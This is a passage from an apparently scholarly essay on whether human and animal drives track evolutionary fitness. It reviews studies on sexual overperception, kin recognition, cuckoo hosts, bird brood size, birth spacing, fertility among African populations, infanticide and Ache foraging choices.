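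Nobody can observe women's interest directly, so Haselton and Buss compared men's ratings of it with women's ratings of their own interest and of other women's. Women might understate their own interest to protect their reputations and exaggerate that of other women, who are rivals, so the true level should lie between those two ratings. In a study of 289 students, who used a scale from −3 to +3, women rated their own interest at −1.69 and other women's at −0.34. Men rated women's interest at 0.12, higher than both. Women also rated men's commitment lower than men rated their own or other men's.

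Haselton and Buss also predicted that men would not overestimate their sisters' interest in other men, because a brother has no mating opportunity to miss. Men rated their sisters' interest about one point lower than other women's. But women rated their brothers' interest almost two points lower than other men's, which the theory had not predicted. A general reluctance to think of siblings as sexual could explain both results, so the sister finding is weaker support for the theory than it appears.

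Real conversations show a similar pattern. In *The Misperception of Sexual Interest* (2012), Perilloux, Easton and Buss had students talk for three minutes with up to five members of the opposite sex. On a seven-point scale, men overestimated their partners' stated interest by 0.78 points on average, and women underestimated it by 0.97. Men whose bodies women found more attractive tended to underestimate women's interest.

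These differences may arise partly because women underreport their interest. *Do Men Overperceive Women's Sexual Interest?* found that men did not change their ratings when they had an incentive to tell the truth, and that women thought other women understated their intentions. Men's estimates may therefore be roughly right. The Psychologist describes research in which women reported more interest when the questions came in a different order. The researchers' best guess was that women's underreporting explained about half of the gap and men's overestimation the rest. Dolan (2021), in *New psychology research suggests sexual perception is more nuanced than previously thought*, reports a study that found no male overestimation and attributed the usual result to flawed methods.

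A much larger speed-dating study, *Sex differences in misperceptions of sexual interest* (Lee, Sidari and colleagues, 2019), raises a different doubt. It covered 3,850 meetings among 1,226 students. Men perceived 0.44 points more interest than women did, after accounting for the interest their partners reported. This difference fell to 0.03 once the analysis also accounted for people's own interest in the partner, their openness to casual sex and how attractive they considered themselves. Both men and women seemed to assume that others shared their feelings, and men were more often interested.

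In *Ultimate and proximate factors underlying sexual overperception bias*, Roth, Samara and Kret (2020) reply that this explains how the bias works but not why it evolved. Similarly, testosterone may make male birds sing, but they may still sing to attract mates. Selection could have produced the bias by making men more easily interested. In *The Role of Emotion Projection, Sexual Desire, and Self-Rated Attractiveness*, a later study of 277 speed dates, Samara, Roth and Kret (2021) found that men overestimated their partners' interest more than women did, but only when they were interested themselves.

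If people assume that others share their feelings in many areas of life, men could overestimate women's interest even if selection had never favoured that particular mistake, though Roth and colleagues are right that such a mechanism does not rule out an evolutionary purpose. The evidence also comes from a narrow group. The average participant in the 83 studies that Obrecht and Agrillo (2026) reviewed in *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age* was 22.9 years old. They also cite research in which men in long-term relationships underestimated their partners' interest.

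The speed-dating results also suggest that people are poor at telling who likes them. In Lee and colleagues' simpler analysis, when a partner's stated interest was one standard deviation higher, participants' estimate of that interest was only 0.11 points higher. Three minutes with a stranger provides very little evidence, though, and a forager would usually have known a possible partner for years. None of these studies measured how many children anyone gained or lost through such errors.

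### Wrong beliefs and wrong choices

A man can act boldly without believing anything false. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, imagine a man for whom approaching a woman is worthwhile if there is at least a 1% chance that she is interested. If he knows that 2% of women are interested, he should approach every woman he meets, even though 98% of them will reject him. An observer might wrongly conclude that he overestimates his chances.

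McKay and Efferson conclude that biased choices are justified when one kind of error does more harm than the other, but that biased beliefs need a further explanation. When something noisy is approaching, it is safer to be ready too early than too late. Some researchers have inferred that people should expect it to arrive sooner than it will. But a person who estimated the arrival time correctly and got ready early would be just as safe, and could use the correct estimate for other decisions. A false belief helps only if an accurate one isn't feasible, perhaps because the necessary brain tissue would use too much energy.

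Inaccuracy about the world is different from inaccuracy about fitness, and only the second is poor tracking. An impala that reacts to every rustle as if it were a lion is often wrong about the world, but its behaviour may be the best available for its fitness. Someone who judges exactly how much sugar a fruit contains, and then eats so much that it harms them, is right about the world but wrong about fitness.

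A bias is a real shortfall if a different response to the same cues would have yielded more fitness and selection could have produced that response. Suppose a false alarm loses 1 unit of fitness and a miss loses 99, so an impala should flee once the chance of a lion reaches 1%, but it waits until the chance reaches 10%. By ignoring a noise with a 5% chance of a lion, it risks an average loss of 4.95 to avoid one of 0.95. If its threshold were 0.1% instead, it would flee from a noise with a 0.5% chance of a lion and lose on average only about 0.5 more than by staying. Too much fear usually does less harm than too little, although an animal that fled constantly would have little time to eat.

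A biased belief can also reduce fitness by affecting other choices. A man who believes that every woman wants him may do well enough at approaching women, but he may also neglect his wife, offend her brothers and misjudge his rivals. To know whether the bias raised his fitness, we would need to count all these effects. Error management studies seldom measure them, so it is easier to explain why a bias might be useful than to show that it was the right size.

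### Recognising brothers and sisters

People can't see relatedness, so they have to infer it. In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that closeness in early childhood serves as a cue of kinship and dulls later sexual attraction. This helps prevent inbreeding, which harms offspring. In a handful of small studies, children of brother and sister or of parent and child died early or had severe disabilities about 30 percentage points more often than other children.

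Suppose a woman would lose 2% of her fitness by rejecting a suitable childhood companion, because she could find another partner who is almost as good, and 30% by having children with a brother. Under the threshold rule, she should avoid any companion with more than about a 7% chance of being her brother, because above that point the expected loss from accepting him is greater than the 2% loss from rejecting him. With a threshold that low, she will sometimes reject men who are not related to her.

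The children of Israeli kibbutzim, whom Tooby and Cosmides use as an example of mismatch, seem to have made this mistake. In 1971 the sociologist Joseph Shepher reported on nearly 2,800 marriages among people raised on kibbutzim. Only about 14 were between members of the same childhood group, and none of those couples had spent all their first six years together. But young people also met many others during military service, and marrying outside the group may have seemed more exciting. In 2009 Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai reported on interviews with 60 adults raised this way. Many recalled being attracted to someone in their group, and few recalled any aversion. Early closeness may therefore reduce attraction less than the marriage figures suggest.

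Taiwan provides a stronger test because the couples had to marry. In many families, parents adopted a baby girl and raised her with their son, whom she later married. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared thousands of these marriages with ordinary arranged ones, in which the couple usually met as adults. Couples raised together had roughly a quarter to a third fewer children and divorced more often. Adopted girls often had low status and were treated harshly, which might explain some of the difference. But Wolf found the effect was strongest when the girl arrived before the age of about three, which fits Westermarck's idea better than that explanation.

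The measured loss is large, but the custom made the false alarm unusually harmful because these couples were already married. A forager who felt no desire for an unrelated companion could look for someone else. The figures therefore show how harmful such a mistake can be, but they give very little evidence of the usual harm to foragers.

People may also use better evidence when they have it. In 2007 Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides asked about 600 people in the United States how much they helped each sibling and how disgusting they would find sex with that sibling. Older siblings had often seen their mother caring for the younger one as a newborn, which is excellent evidence of kinship. Among those who had, the number of years they had lived with the younger sibling made little difference to their answers. Younger siblings could not have seen this, and they reported more help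 and more disgust the longer they had lived with the older one. The cues seemed to have these effects regardless of what people consciously believed about who was related to them.

The study suggests that the same cues guide both generosity and sexual avoidance, although it relied on self-reports. It also helps explain how an imperfect cue could serve foragers fairly well. Suppose 80% of the children a forager grew up with were full siblings and the rest were unrelated. Their average relatedness would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If helping lowered the forager's fitness by 1 and raised the recipient's by 3, Hamilton's rule would put the average gain from helping any of these children at 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2. A forager who knew which children were siblings would help only them and gain an average of 0.8 × (0.5 × 3 − 1) = 0.4. Relying on the cue would therefore secure half the gain possible with perfect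 knowledge, which is still better than helping nobody.

### Cuckoos and their hosts

Some animals exploit other animals' imperfect cues. A female cuckoo lays an egg in the nest of a smaller bird, and the young cuckoo pushes the host's eggs and chicks out soon after hatching. The hosts then feed it for weeks, often until it is several times their size. They lose the whole brood, and the loss is not caused by any modern change in their environment.

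A bird that tries to remove a cuckoo's egg may throw out one of its own instead, because many cuckoo eggs closely resemble the host's. Suppose reed warblers lay four eggs, and the cuckoo removes one when she lays hers. If the parents reject an egg, they choose the cuckoo's 70% of the time. Rejection then saves an average of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 young when there is a cuckoo egg and loses one when there is not. By the threshold rule, the parents should reject an odd-looking egg only if the chance of a cuckoo egg is more than 1 / (1 + 2.1), or 32%.

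In 1996 Nick Davies, Michael Brooke and Alex Kacelnik calculated from experiments with model eggs that reed warblers should accept an egg that resembles their own unless the chance that it is a cuckoo's exceeds a threshold of between 19% and 41%. In Britain, cuckoos laid in only about 6% of reed warbler nests. The warblers usually accepted the model eggs but rejected them much more often after seeing a cuckoo at the nest, as the calculation predicts.

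With the invented figures above, the warblers would lose 6% of their young if they accepted every egg and about 26% if they rejected an egg from every nest. A bird that never confused the eggs would still lose 1.5%, because the cuckoo would already have removed one egg from 6% of nests. Most of the 6% loss therefore occurs because the eggs are hard to tell apart, and the warblers' caution about rejecting eggs prevents a much larger loss.

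This defence works less well for the dunnock, a small brown bird that lays bright blue eggs but accepts the cuckoo's pale, speckled ones. Cuckoos use only about 2% of dunnock nests, but a speckled egg among blue ones is almost certainly a cuckoo's, which puts the chance of parasitism far above any plausible threshold for rejection. Dunnocks may not have evolved the ability to notice the odd egg, which would be an adaptive lag. A dunnock that rejected cuckoo eggs would have an advantage of at most 2%, so rejection would take at least about 700 generations to spread. Chaucer mentioned cuckoos killing dunnocks in the 1380s, perhaps 300 dunnock generations ago, but nobody knows how much earlier the parasitism began.

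The biologist Stephen Rothstein made a similar case for lag among North American birds that accept the eggs of cowbirds, which also lay in other birds' nests. Many of these eggs look nothing like the host's. Others answer that some hosts have bills too small to remove a cowbird egg and would have to abandon the nest, which can reduce their breeding success more than raising the cowbird would. This explanation is plausible for small hosts late in the season, when there is little time to nest again, but less so for birds that could easily carry the egg away.

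Host behavior can also change quickly. Cuckoos in Japan began using the nests of azure-winged magpies only in the last several decades, at first with great success. Hiroshi Nakamura and colleagues found that magpies rejected more foreign eggs in places where cuckoos had been using their nests for longer. Learning may explain some of this difference, but the pattern suggests that a large lag need not last long when it greatly reduces fitness.

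A warbler will feed a huge cuckoo chick that looks nothing like its own young, which is harder to explain. Arnon Lotem proposed in 1993 that learning to recognize its chicks would do the bird more harm than good. If a bird learned from its first brood what its chicks look like and rejected any that differed, it would reject its own chicks for the rest of its life if a cuckoo took over that first nest. With four broods and a 6% chance of a cuckoo in each, the bird would lose about 0.17 later broods on average this way. It would also detect a cuckoo chick in about 0.17 later broods, but by then the cuckoo would have killed the other chicks, so detecting it would save only some effort and perhaps the time to breed again.

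Learning what eggs look like is safer, because the bird's own eggs are usually in the nest beside the cuckoo's. But Lotem's argument applies only to birds that learn what chicks look like in this way, and some hosts do reject chicks. Naomi Langmore and colleagues reported in 2003 that superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandoned about 40% of the Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks in their nests. If a host could evolve something similar and has not, uncertainty alone does not explain why its parental care falls short.

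### Wasps that mate with orchids

Some Australian orchids attract male wasps by producing the same scent as female wasps. A male lands on the flower, tries to mate with it and picks up pollen, which he carries to the next flower that deceives him. The orchid provides no nectar, so he gains nothing.

A male's eagerness still makes sense if real females are scarce and other males reach them quickly. If waiting to be sure would make him miss 10% of his chances with real females, while mating with orchids wastes 3% of his time, he would do better to keep making the mistake. Males also learn to avoid places where they have found orchids, which reduces the waste without making them slower to approach females elsewhere.

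Some of the losses are more than trivial. Anne Gaskett and colleagues reported in 2008 that males of one wasp species often ejaculate on *Cryptostylis* orchids, which wastes sperm as well as time. As in fig wasps, females need sperm to produce daughters. In another species, the females have no wings and depend on males to carry them to food. Bob Wong and Florian Schiestl found in 2002 that these females attracted fewer males when orchids were nearby. A male's mistake can therefore reduce a female's fitness as well as his own, but her loss would not affect selection on males unless the two were related. These experiments measured visits and wasted sperm, not lost offspring, so how much fitness either sex loses is unknown.

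## Competing drives and the number of children

Even an animal whose cues are always accurate has limited time and energy. A forager who spends the morning digging roots cannot spend it nursing a sick child, and food used for growing taller cannot also be used for a pregnancy. Biologists call these conflicts life-history trade-offs. Hunger, fear, sexual desire and parental love compete for the same hours, so an animal that fully satisfied one of them would usually have fewer descendants than one that balanced them.

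Sometimes the best compromise neglects one goal entirely. Suppose a man has six spare hours a day, and each hour he spends getting food for his children adds 1 unit to his fitness. A second marriage would add 10, but he has no chance of one unless he spends all six hours courting. If that chance is 40%, courting adds 4 on average and feeding his children adds 6, so his fitness is higher if he doesn't court at all. If the chance is 80%, courting adds 8, so his fitness is higher if he leaves the feeding to others. Spending three hours on each adds only 3 in either case. Someone who studied only the children of a man with the 80% chance would wrongly conclude that he loved them too little for his own fitness.

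Something like this may happen among the Hadza, who forage in northern Tanzania. *Review of Demography and Evolutionary Ecology of Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (Borgerhoff Mulder, 2017) lists findings from a long study by the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones. Men with a reputation as good hunters had more wives and younger ones, but their children were less likely to survive. Children who were large for their age were less likely to die, but each further gain in size reduced the risk by less. So beyond some point, a mother may increase her fitness more by putting food toward another child.

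To judge such compromises, researchers need an outcome that combines the effects of several drives. The one they have studied most is the number of children who survive.

### Brood size in birds

Before David Lack, ornithologists thought that birds in dangerous places laid more eggs so that the species would survive. Lack proposed instead that selection among individuals leads birds to lay the number of eggs from which they can feed the most young. His hypothesis predicts that parents will raise fewer young if researchers add or remove chicks. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder report that some experiments fit this prediction, but in others the enlarged broods did best, and occasionally the reduced ones did.

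*Parental energy and fitness costs in birds* (Deerenberg 1996) gives figures from the kestrel experiments for both the extra young and the harm to the parents. Deerenberg and two colleagues moved pairs of week-old chicks between nests in the Netherlands, then used reports of dead ringed birds to find out how long the parents lived. Of the parents that raised two extra chicks, 60% died before the end of the first winter, compared with 29% of the others. Most of the extra deaths came in the winter, months after the chicks had left the nest.

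If a kestrel had the same brood size and the same chance of survival every year, these figures would imply the following lifetime totals:

| Brood | Young fledged per season | Parent's chance of surviving the year | Expected breeding seasons | Young fledged per lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chicks removed | 2.95 | 78% | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Unchanged | 4.61 | 67% | 3.0 | 13.8 |
| Two chicks added | 6.35 | 40% | 1.7 | 10.6 |

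The calculation gives slightly more young for unchanged broods, as a version of Lack's hypothesis that counts the parents' later seasons would predict. But the survival figures depend on only 63 reports of dead birds. The share of parents that returned to the study area fell much less, from 50% with unchanged broods to 46% with enlarged ones. With those rates, the same calculation gives about 9.3 young for unchanged broods and 11.9 for enlarged ones. Return rates miss birds that moved away, so the reports of deaths are better evidence that extra chicks harm parents, but there are too few reports to establish that the kestrels' own brood size was the best one.

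Extra chicks may also do worse later. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) reports that kestrels and collared flycatchers from enlarged broods were less likely to breed, and that those that did breed laid fewer eggs in their first year.

Kestrels seem to suffer more than most birds from raising extra chicks. Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival*, combined 58 estimates from brood-size experiments with 20 from natural differences in clutch size. On average, an extra chick would lower a parent's chance of surviving the year from 50% to about 49%. Winder and colleagues calculate that many birds would gain a little fitness by laying more eggs. If the true harm is near the upper end of their estimates, however, larger clutches would reduce fitness in almost every case. Some harm may also appear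 only after several years of raising extra chicks. Jackdaws lived shorter lives when researchers enlarged their broods year after year.

Birds that naturally laid more eggs, however, also survived better, presumably because healthy birds with good territories can do both. Researchers who only observed these birds would conclude that raising more young is harmless. In humans, researchers cannot test the effect by moving babies between families.

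### Birth spacing among foragers

Women usually have one baby at a time, so the nearest human equivalent of brood size is the interval between births. Suppose a woman has twenty fertile years. If she gives birth every two years and 20% of her children survive, she raises two. If she gives birth every four years and 60% survive, she raises three. If she waits five years and 65% survive, she raises 2.6. The best interval depends on how much each extra year between births improves the children's survival.

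Blurton Jones and the biologist Richard Sibly made the first test of this kind in 1978, on the !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari Desert in southern Africa. !Kung women walked long distances for nuts and roots, carrying their young children. A woman with closely spaced children would have had to carry two of them as well as the food. Blurton Jones and Sibly calculated that this load became much heavier when births were less than about four years apart, and about four years was also the usual interval. In 1986 Blurton Jones reported that children born after short intervals had died more often, and that intervals of about four years left the most surviving children.

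This result was impressive because the load was estimated from data on walking and weight, independently of the birth records it was used to explain. Later studies of the !Kung gave it less support. Renee Pennington and Henry Harpending found no sign that women with more births lost a larger share of their children. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder point out that both findings could be true. A baby born too soon after the last may deprive the older child of milk, while a large family also provides helpers and allies.

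The low !Kung birth rate may not have been typical of the past either. Women averaged about five births, and the population was not growing. Blurton Jones, Hawkes and O'Connell's *Some current ideas about the evolution of the human life history* mentions Harpending's proposal that sexually transmitted infections lowered the birth rate after herders arrived in larger numbers in the 1950s. If so, disease lengthened some of the gaps between births, and their match with the best interval was partly luck.

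In a later study of the Hadza, Blurton Jones tried to correct the faults of his earlier work. He took account of each child's age, looked at the intervals before and after its birth together, and allowed for differences between mothers. Hadza women again seemed to space their births close to the best interval, though with more short intervals than he had predicted, some of which came from doubtful records. Borgerhoff Mulder reports another explanation for the short intervals, that fathers do better with them because they may not stay married to the same woman. Haig (2014) argues in *Interbirth intervals* that the infant's genes generally favour a longer wait before the next birth.

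The results were different for the Ache of Paraguay, who lived by foraging in the forest until the 1970s. Ache women averaged about eight births. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado found that shorter intervals between births were associated with more child deaths, but the increase was so small that women would have raised the most children by having them much closer together than they did. Blurton Jones (2016), in *Inter-birth intervals*, notes that the arrival of the next baby had no significant effect on whether an Ache child died, and that the time since the previous birth had only a small effect.

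One possible reason is that Ache women avoided the birth intervals that would have done the most harm. They warned each other that a new baby would leave too little milk for the older child. If nearly everyone heeds such a warning, the records will contain few of the deaths it is meant to prevent. Help from relatives may also hide the harm. A grandmother can do more good by helping a daughter who has had children too quickly than one who has few, so the children survive and their death rate does not rise. Hill and Hurtado add that food may have been plentiful in the years they studied.

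Hill and Hurtado's work on when women start having children produced a closer fit. A girl who grows for longer becomes heavier, and heavier Ache women conceived again sooner, but waiting uses up fertile years and brings a risk of dying before the first birth. They calculated the age at which these effects balance, and it was close to the actual average of 17.5. When they used !Kung growth and death rates instead, the best age rose to 19, close to the !Kung average. However, the calculation overestimated Ache women's weight at first birth. It also concerns the timing of maturity, which a girl's desires do little to control.

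### Births and survivors among African farmers

For years, no study of humans found a point beyond which more births left a woman with fewer surviving children. In 2002 Beverly Strassmann and Brenda Gillespie found one among the Dogon, millet farmers in Mali. The predicted number of children surviving to age ten was highest, at 4.1, for women with 10.5 births. They concluded that 83% of women had close to this number of births.

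"Near" covered 7 to 13 births, because the predicted number of surviving children over that range stayed within the margin of error around the peak. The lower edge of that margin was 3.4 survivors, so a woman could count as near the optimum while raising 17% fewer children than the peak number. That is a large loss by the standards of selection. The result still shows that Dogon women were not having far too few children for their own fitness. *Cooperation and Competition in a Cliff-Dwelling People* reports that ten was the most common number of births, and that rural Dogon showed no interest in cheap contraceptives when they arrived in 2010.

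The Dogon may be exceptional. *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* (Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson, 2012) used surveys from 27 African countries, covering 163,827 births to 101,195 mothers. On average, 5.9 children reached their fifth birthday for every one who died. Each additional birth to a mother lowered each of her children's odds of reaching that age by 14%, after adjusting for factors such as her age, height, education and wealth.

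A 14% fall is not enough to make small families best. Suppose the odds of survival are 5.9 for the children of a woman with four births, and fall by 14% with each further birth. With eight births they are 5.9 × 0.86⁴, or about 3.2, which means that 76% of her children survive. The totals are:

| Births | Share of children who reach age five | Surviving children |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86% | 3.4 |
| 6 | 81% | 4.9 |
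| 8 | 76% | 6.1 |
| 10 | 70% | 7.0 |
| 12 | 64% | 7.7 |
| 14 | 57% | 7.9 |
| 15 | 53% | 7.9 |
| 18 | 42% | 7.5 |

A woman with eight births has 23% fewer surviving children than one with 14 or 15. Lawson and colleagues themselves predict that in Mali the number of surviving children peaks at about 14 births for tall, educated, wealthy women in towns, and at about 19 for short, uneducated, poor women in the countryside. Averages in the 27 countries ranged from 3.3 to 7.3 births, and populations without modern contraception rarely average more than eight.

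The optimal number of children is higher for poor women because extra births do less relative harm to their children. Where malaria and diarrhoea kill many children however well their parents care for them, a mother gains little by having fewer children and investing more in each. Lawson and colleagues likewise found that, across countries, an additional birth generally reduced children's odds of survival more where more children survived. The reduction was 11% in Chad and 19% in Lesotho.

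### Whether the missing births are a real loss

By these figures, women could have raised 30% more children by giving birth 14 times instead of 8. A design with that advantage would replace its rivals in about 53 generations, or 1,300 years. So either no such design could arise, or the surveys missed some of the harm that extra births do.

The predicted optimum lies beyond most of the data, since fewer than 5% of the mothers had more than ten births. To have 14 children between the ages of 18 and 42, a woman would have to give birth every 22 months. Having 19 would require a birth every 16 months, with each conception about seven months after the previous birth. Lawson and colleagues found that short intervals greatly increased the risk of death. Among mothers under 25, who can have many children only by having them quickly, each birth lowered the odds of survival by 28% rather than 14%.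 Using 28% throughout the calculation above would put the peak at eight births.

The Dogon rate falls between these two. Each additional child in a Dogon family raised the odds of a child's death by 26%, which is the same as lowering the odds of survival by 21%. At that rate, the calculation peaks at ten births. This matches actual Dogon families partly by coincidence, because the starting odds of 5.9 are too favourable for Mali. The result still shows how strongly the peak depends on the rate, which is uncertain.

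Births may also reduce fitness in ways that do not show up in the deaths of young children. In the calculation above, eight births would be best if each birth also reduced the mother's number of surviving children by about 0.55 in some other way. Her own risk of death is unlikely to account for that much. Even if one birth in fifty killed the mother, and her death meant three fewer surviving children, the average loss would be only 0.06 of a child per birth. Damage to her health that delayed later pregnancies could add to this, but Blurton Jones found no sign of such damage among Hadza women. Those who had children quickly when young went on having them quickly.

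Children from large families might instead have fewer children of their own. Gillespie and colleagues followed 437 eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finnish women, their 2,888 children and their 6,470 grandchildren. In families without land, each extra birth added fewer grandchildren once a woman had had about seven children, close to the average of 6.6. Landowning families showed no such decline. Fewer of the children in large landowning families grew up to have children, but those who did had more.

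Where parents leave land or cattle, brothers compete for the inheritance. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder find that large families have reduced the later reproduction of surviving children only where parents pass on such wealth. Foragers have little to inherit, and !Kung with more siblings tended to have more children, perhaps because they shared food and looked after one another's children. Competition over inheritance therefore cannot explain why foragers did not have more children.

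Differences between women could make them appear to have fewer children than would maximize their fitness, even if they don't. Suppose strong women can raise eight children and weak women four, and each woman has exactly the number she can raise. A survey will show that women with more births have more surviving children, even though having another child would reduce any woman's fitness. The same problem arises with healthy birds that lay large clutches. Davison and Gurven (2021), in *Human uniqueness?*, found a similar pattern between populations, with survival and fertility tending to rise together across small-scale societies.

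Lawson and colleagues looked for this effect and found little. When they adjusted for mothers' height, wealth and other advantages, the estimated harm from each birth fell slightly, from 16% to 14%. It should have risen if differences between mothers had been hiding some of the harm. But height and wealth are rough measures of what a woman can manage. Twin births are closer to an experiment, because they enlarge a family whether or not the mother is ready. Gillespie and colleagues cite research finding that bearing twins increased a woman's fitness only where food was plentiful and reliable, which suggests that many mothers elsewhere had little to spare.

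Correcting another possible error would make the shortfall larger. When a baby dies, its mother stops breastfeeding and may soon conceive again, so a death can cause a birth rather than the reverse. When Lawson and colleagues allowed for the births that followed each child, the fall in the odds of survival with each birth shrank from 14% to 10%. If the lower figure is right, the best number of births is even higher than they predicted.

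It also matters whether a woman's desires or her body limited how many children she had. Hunger, hard work and frequent breastfeeding all make conception less likely. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder think these bodily responses explain much of the variation in family size before modern contraception, and that women seldom had to weigh the consequences of another birth. The evidence from foragers is mixed. Heavier Ache women conceived sooner, and Hadza women had fewer births in years without rain, but larger Hadza women did not have more children.

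Where the body limits the number of births, a stronger wish for children would have changed little. A !Kung couple who already had sex regularly could not have had many more births simply by wanting them. A shortfall in births would come from the design of the reproductive system and would be weak evidence about sexual desire or parental love. Drives matter more where people have a choice, such as when to marry, how long to breastfeed and whether to keep a newborn. Breastfeeding involves both choice and the body's limits, because a mother who comforts her baby with milk many times a day also delays her next pregnancy.

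Women also stop having children decades before they die, which looks like another loss. Hill and Hurtado found that Ache women gained far less by helping their grandchildren than they would have by continuing to give birth. But female chimpanzees also stop reproducing by about 40, and few live much longer. Blurton Jones and colleagues therefore think that the trait to explain is women's long life after their last birth. On that view, women gained extra years in which they could be useful, rather than giving up fertile years to become grandmothers. Living grandmothers did improve the survival of Hadza children.

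### When parents killed newborns

Infanticide, which Sotala cites as an early form of family limitation, could raise or lower a parent's fitness, depending on what would have happened to the child and its siblings otherwise.

In 1984 Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy reported on the Ayoreo, who lived by foraging and gardening in Bolivia and Paraguay. In their study, 54 of 141 births (38%) ended in infanticide. Young women were the most likely to kill a newborn, often because the father had left or the relationship was unstable. Some had buried several infants before they settled with a husband and raised other children with great care. Mothers also killed twins, infants with deformities and babies born too soon after an older sibling.

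Suppose a woman without a husband gives birth while she is still nursing an older child. Keeping the baby lowers the older child's chance of reaching adulthood from 70% to 50% and delays her next birth by two years. If she could expect to raise three children in twenty fertile years, each year of delay means 0.15 fewer children. Keeping the baby therefore reduces the number of other children she can expect to raise by 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Killing the baby leaves her with more descendants on average if its chance of reaching adulthood is only 30%, but fewer if its chance is 70%.

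The Ayoreo mothers' behavior fits this reasoning, because they killed infants mostly when a baby's prospects were poor or its care would have endangered another child. This is evidence that parental feeling responded to the right conditions, but it doesn't show that the mothers' threshold for killing an infant was the right one for fitness. Testing that would require comparing them with women who kept their babies in the same situation, but those women probably had more help. The Ayoreo had also lived through war, epidemics and the move to mission settlements, so their 38% infanticide rate may be unusually high.

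Among the Ache, the people who killed a child were often not its parents. Hill and Hillard Kaplan reported in 1988 that 43% of Ache children whose father had died and whose mother had remarried were dead by the age of 15, compared with 19% of those who grew up with both parents. Some died of illness or neglect, but other band members also killed orphans, whom they would otherwise have had to feed. This may have increased the killers' fitness, but it is unlikely to have increased the dead father's, and a mother who could not protect her child lost the years of care she had put into it. The custom also made a father's death more dangerous for his children, so a mother who gave up a fatherless newborn may have been responding correctly to a threat from her neighbours.

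Even when infanticide was an Ayoreo woman's best remaining choice, she would have done better if she had conceived only with men who stayed, because she would have avoided a wasted pregnancy. If raising the child would have lowered the mother's fitness in 54 of 141 births, then parental love may have tracked fitness well in these cases while sexual desire did not. But young women also found lasting husbands through their sexual relationships, and they could not know beforehand which men would leave.

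## Food, status and revenge in small-scale societies

Counts of surviving children combine the effects of many drives. To separate these effects better, researchers have recorded which foods people pursue, whether high-status men have more children, and how many offspring killers have. Most of these records come from societies that anthropologists reached only in the twentieth century, and none of those societies lived exactly as ancestral foragers did.

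### What living foragers can show

When anthropologists weighed the food that the Ache gathered and timed the work in the early 1980s, the Ache no longer foraged full-time. They lived mainly at a farming settlement sponsored by a Catholic mission and spent about a quarter of their days foraging in the forest. Hill, Kaplan and colleagues (1987), in *Foraging Decisions Among Ache Hunter-Gatherers*, see no reason why people on long forest trips should choose food by different criteria than before. But they claim that their findings describe the past only to the extent that the foods, tools and other conditions have stayed the same.

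Living foragers may also differ from ancestral ones because farmers have taken the better land. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, suggest that poor habitats may have made modern foragers more equal than earlier ones. Some foragers on the west coast of North America lived in dense, settled communities with chiefs, whereas nomadic foragers typically make decisions by consensus.

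The best-known studies of revenge describe two Amazonian peoples, the Yanomamö and the Waorani, who grow crops as well as hunt and gather, and so are not foragers. Ferguson (2015) argues in *History, explanation, and war among the Yanomami* that slave raids, steel tools and new diseases had profoundly changed Yanomamö life before any anthropologist arrived. Slavers reached the surrounding rivers from the 1620s, and steel axes later made it much easier to clear gardens.

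These peoples are therefore better evidence of how a drive responds to particular conditions than of how often our ancestors met those conditions. They are still more useful than city dwellers, because most had little contraception or modern medicine.

### Which foods the Ache took

Behavioural ecologists test food choices against a rule from research on animals. A forager who comes across a food should take it if it yields more calories per hour of pursuit and processing than she gets per hour of foraging overall, including the time she spends searching.

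Suppose a forager averages 1,000 calories an hour overall. She should leave a nest of grubs that would yield 400 calories for half an hour's digging, because she can expect 500 from foraging elsewhere in that time. She should stop for a fruit tree that yields 600 calories in half an hour. If a better tool raised her overall return to 1,500 calories an hour, she should pass up the tree too, however common such trees were.

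In 1982 Kristen Hawkes, Kim Hill and James O'Connell reported that all 16 foods they had seen the Ache take passed this test. Hill and colleagues repeated it with new data from nine forest trips, and 25 of 26 foods passed. Men averaged 1,339 calories an hour overall and women 1,221, before processing. Some of the returns after encounter were:

| Food | Calories per hour after encounter |
|---|---|
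| Honey (the most often sampled kind) | 20,609 |
| Deer | 15,398 |
| White-lipped peccary, a wild pig | 5,323 |
| Palm starch and shoots | 2,436 |
| Capuchin monkey | 1,370 |
| Bamboo larvae | 936 |

Only the bamboo larvae, which mostly women collected, failed. They are rich in fat, which may make them worth more than their calories suggest.

Most foods that people take will pass this test even if they choose rather carelessly, because search time lowers the overall return but not the return after encounter. The result is therefore less impressive than it would be if each food had an even chance of passing, in which case the odds of the first 16 all passing would be about 1 in 65,000. The researchers also had no measured returns for the hundreds of edible fruits, birds and insects that the Ache ignored, though they expected those returns to be very poor.

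The way choices changed with circumstances is stronger evidence. Men with bows hunted monkeys and small birds, but men with shotguns, whose overall return was higher, ignored them, as the rule predicts. Men with bows also passed up monkeys on 18 recorded occasions. Ten times conditions were bad (it was almost dark, for example), and seven times the men were already chasing peccaries.

Ache men also said they would rather meet peccaries than an armadillo, although an armadillo above ground yields more than three times as many calories per hour. Their preference fits the return over a whole day, because an armadillo hunt lasts only about 12 minutes, while a peccary hunt takes more than five hours of a man's time. Hill and colleagues calculate that over 400 minutes, a man who meets peccaries can expect 4,637 calories an hour, against 1,825 for one who meets an armadillo and then forages as usual.

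Hawkes, O'Connell and colleagues (1985), in *How Much Is Enough?*, found that data from the Ache and other groups generally supported predictions from foraging theory and contradicted an older idea in anthropology that hunter-gatherers need little and stop when they have enough. So the Ache data show a good fit between appetite and calories when people chose among foods they came across, but they do not show how much an occasional poor choice reduced a person's number of descendants.

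### Why men hunted when palms gave more calories

Ache men hunted for about seven hours a day and averaged 1,340 calories an hour. Hill and colleagues estimate that they could have obtained about 2,630 an hour, almost twice as many, by only cutting palms for starch and shoots. The forest had about 300 palms per square kilometre, and roughly one in four contained good starch.

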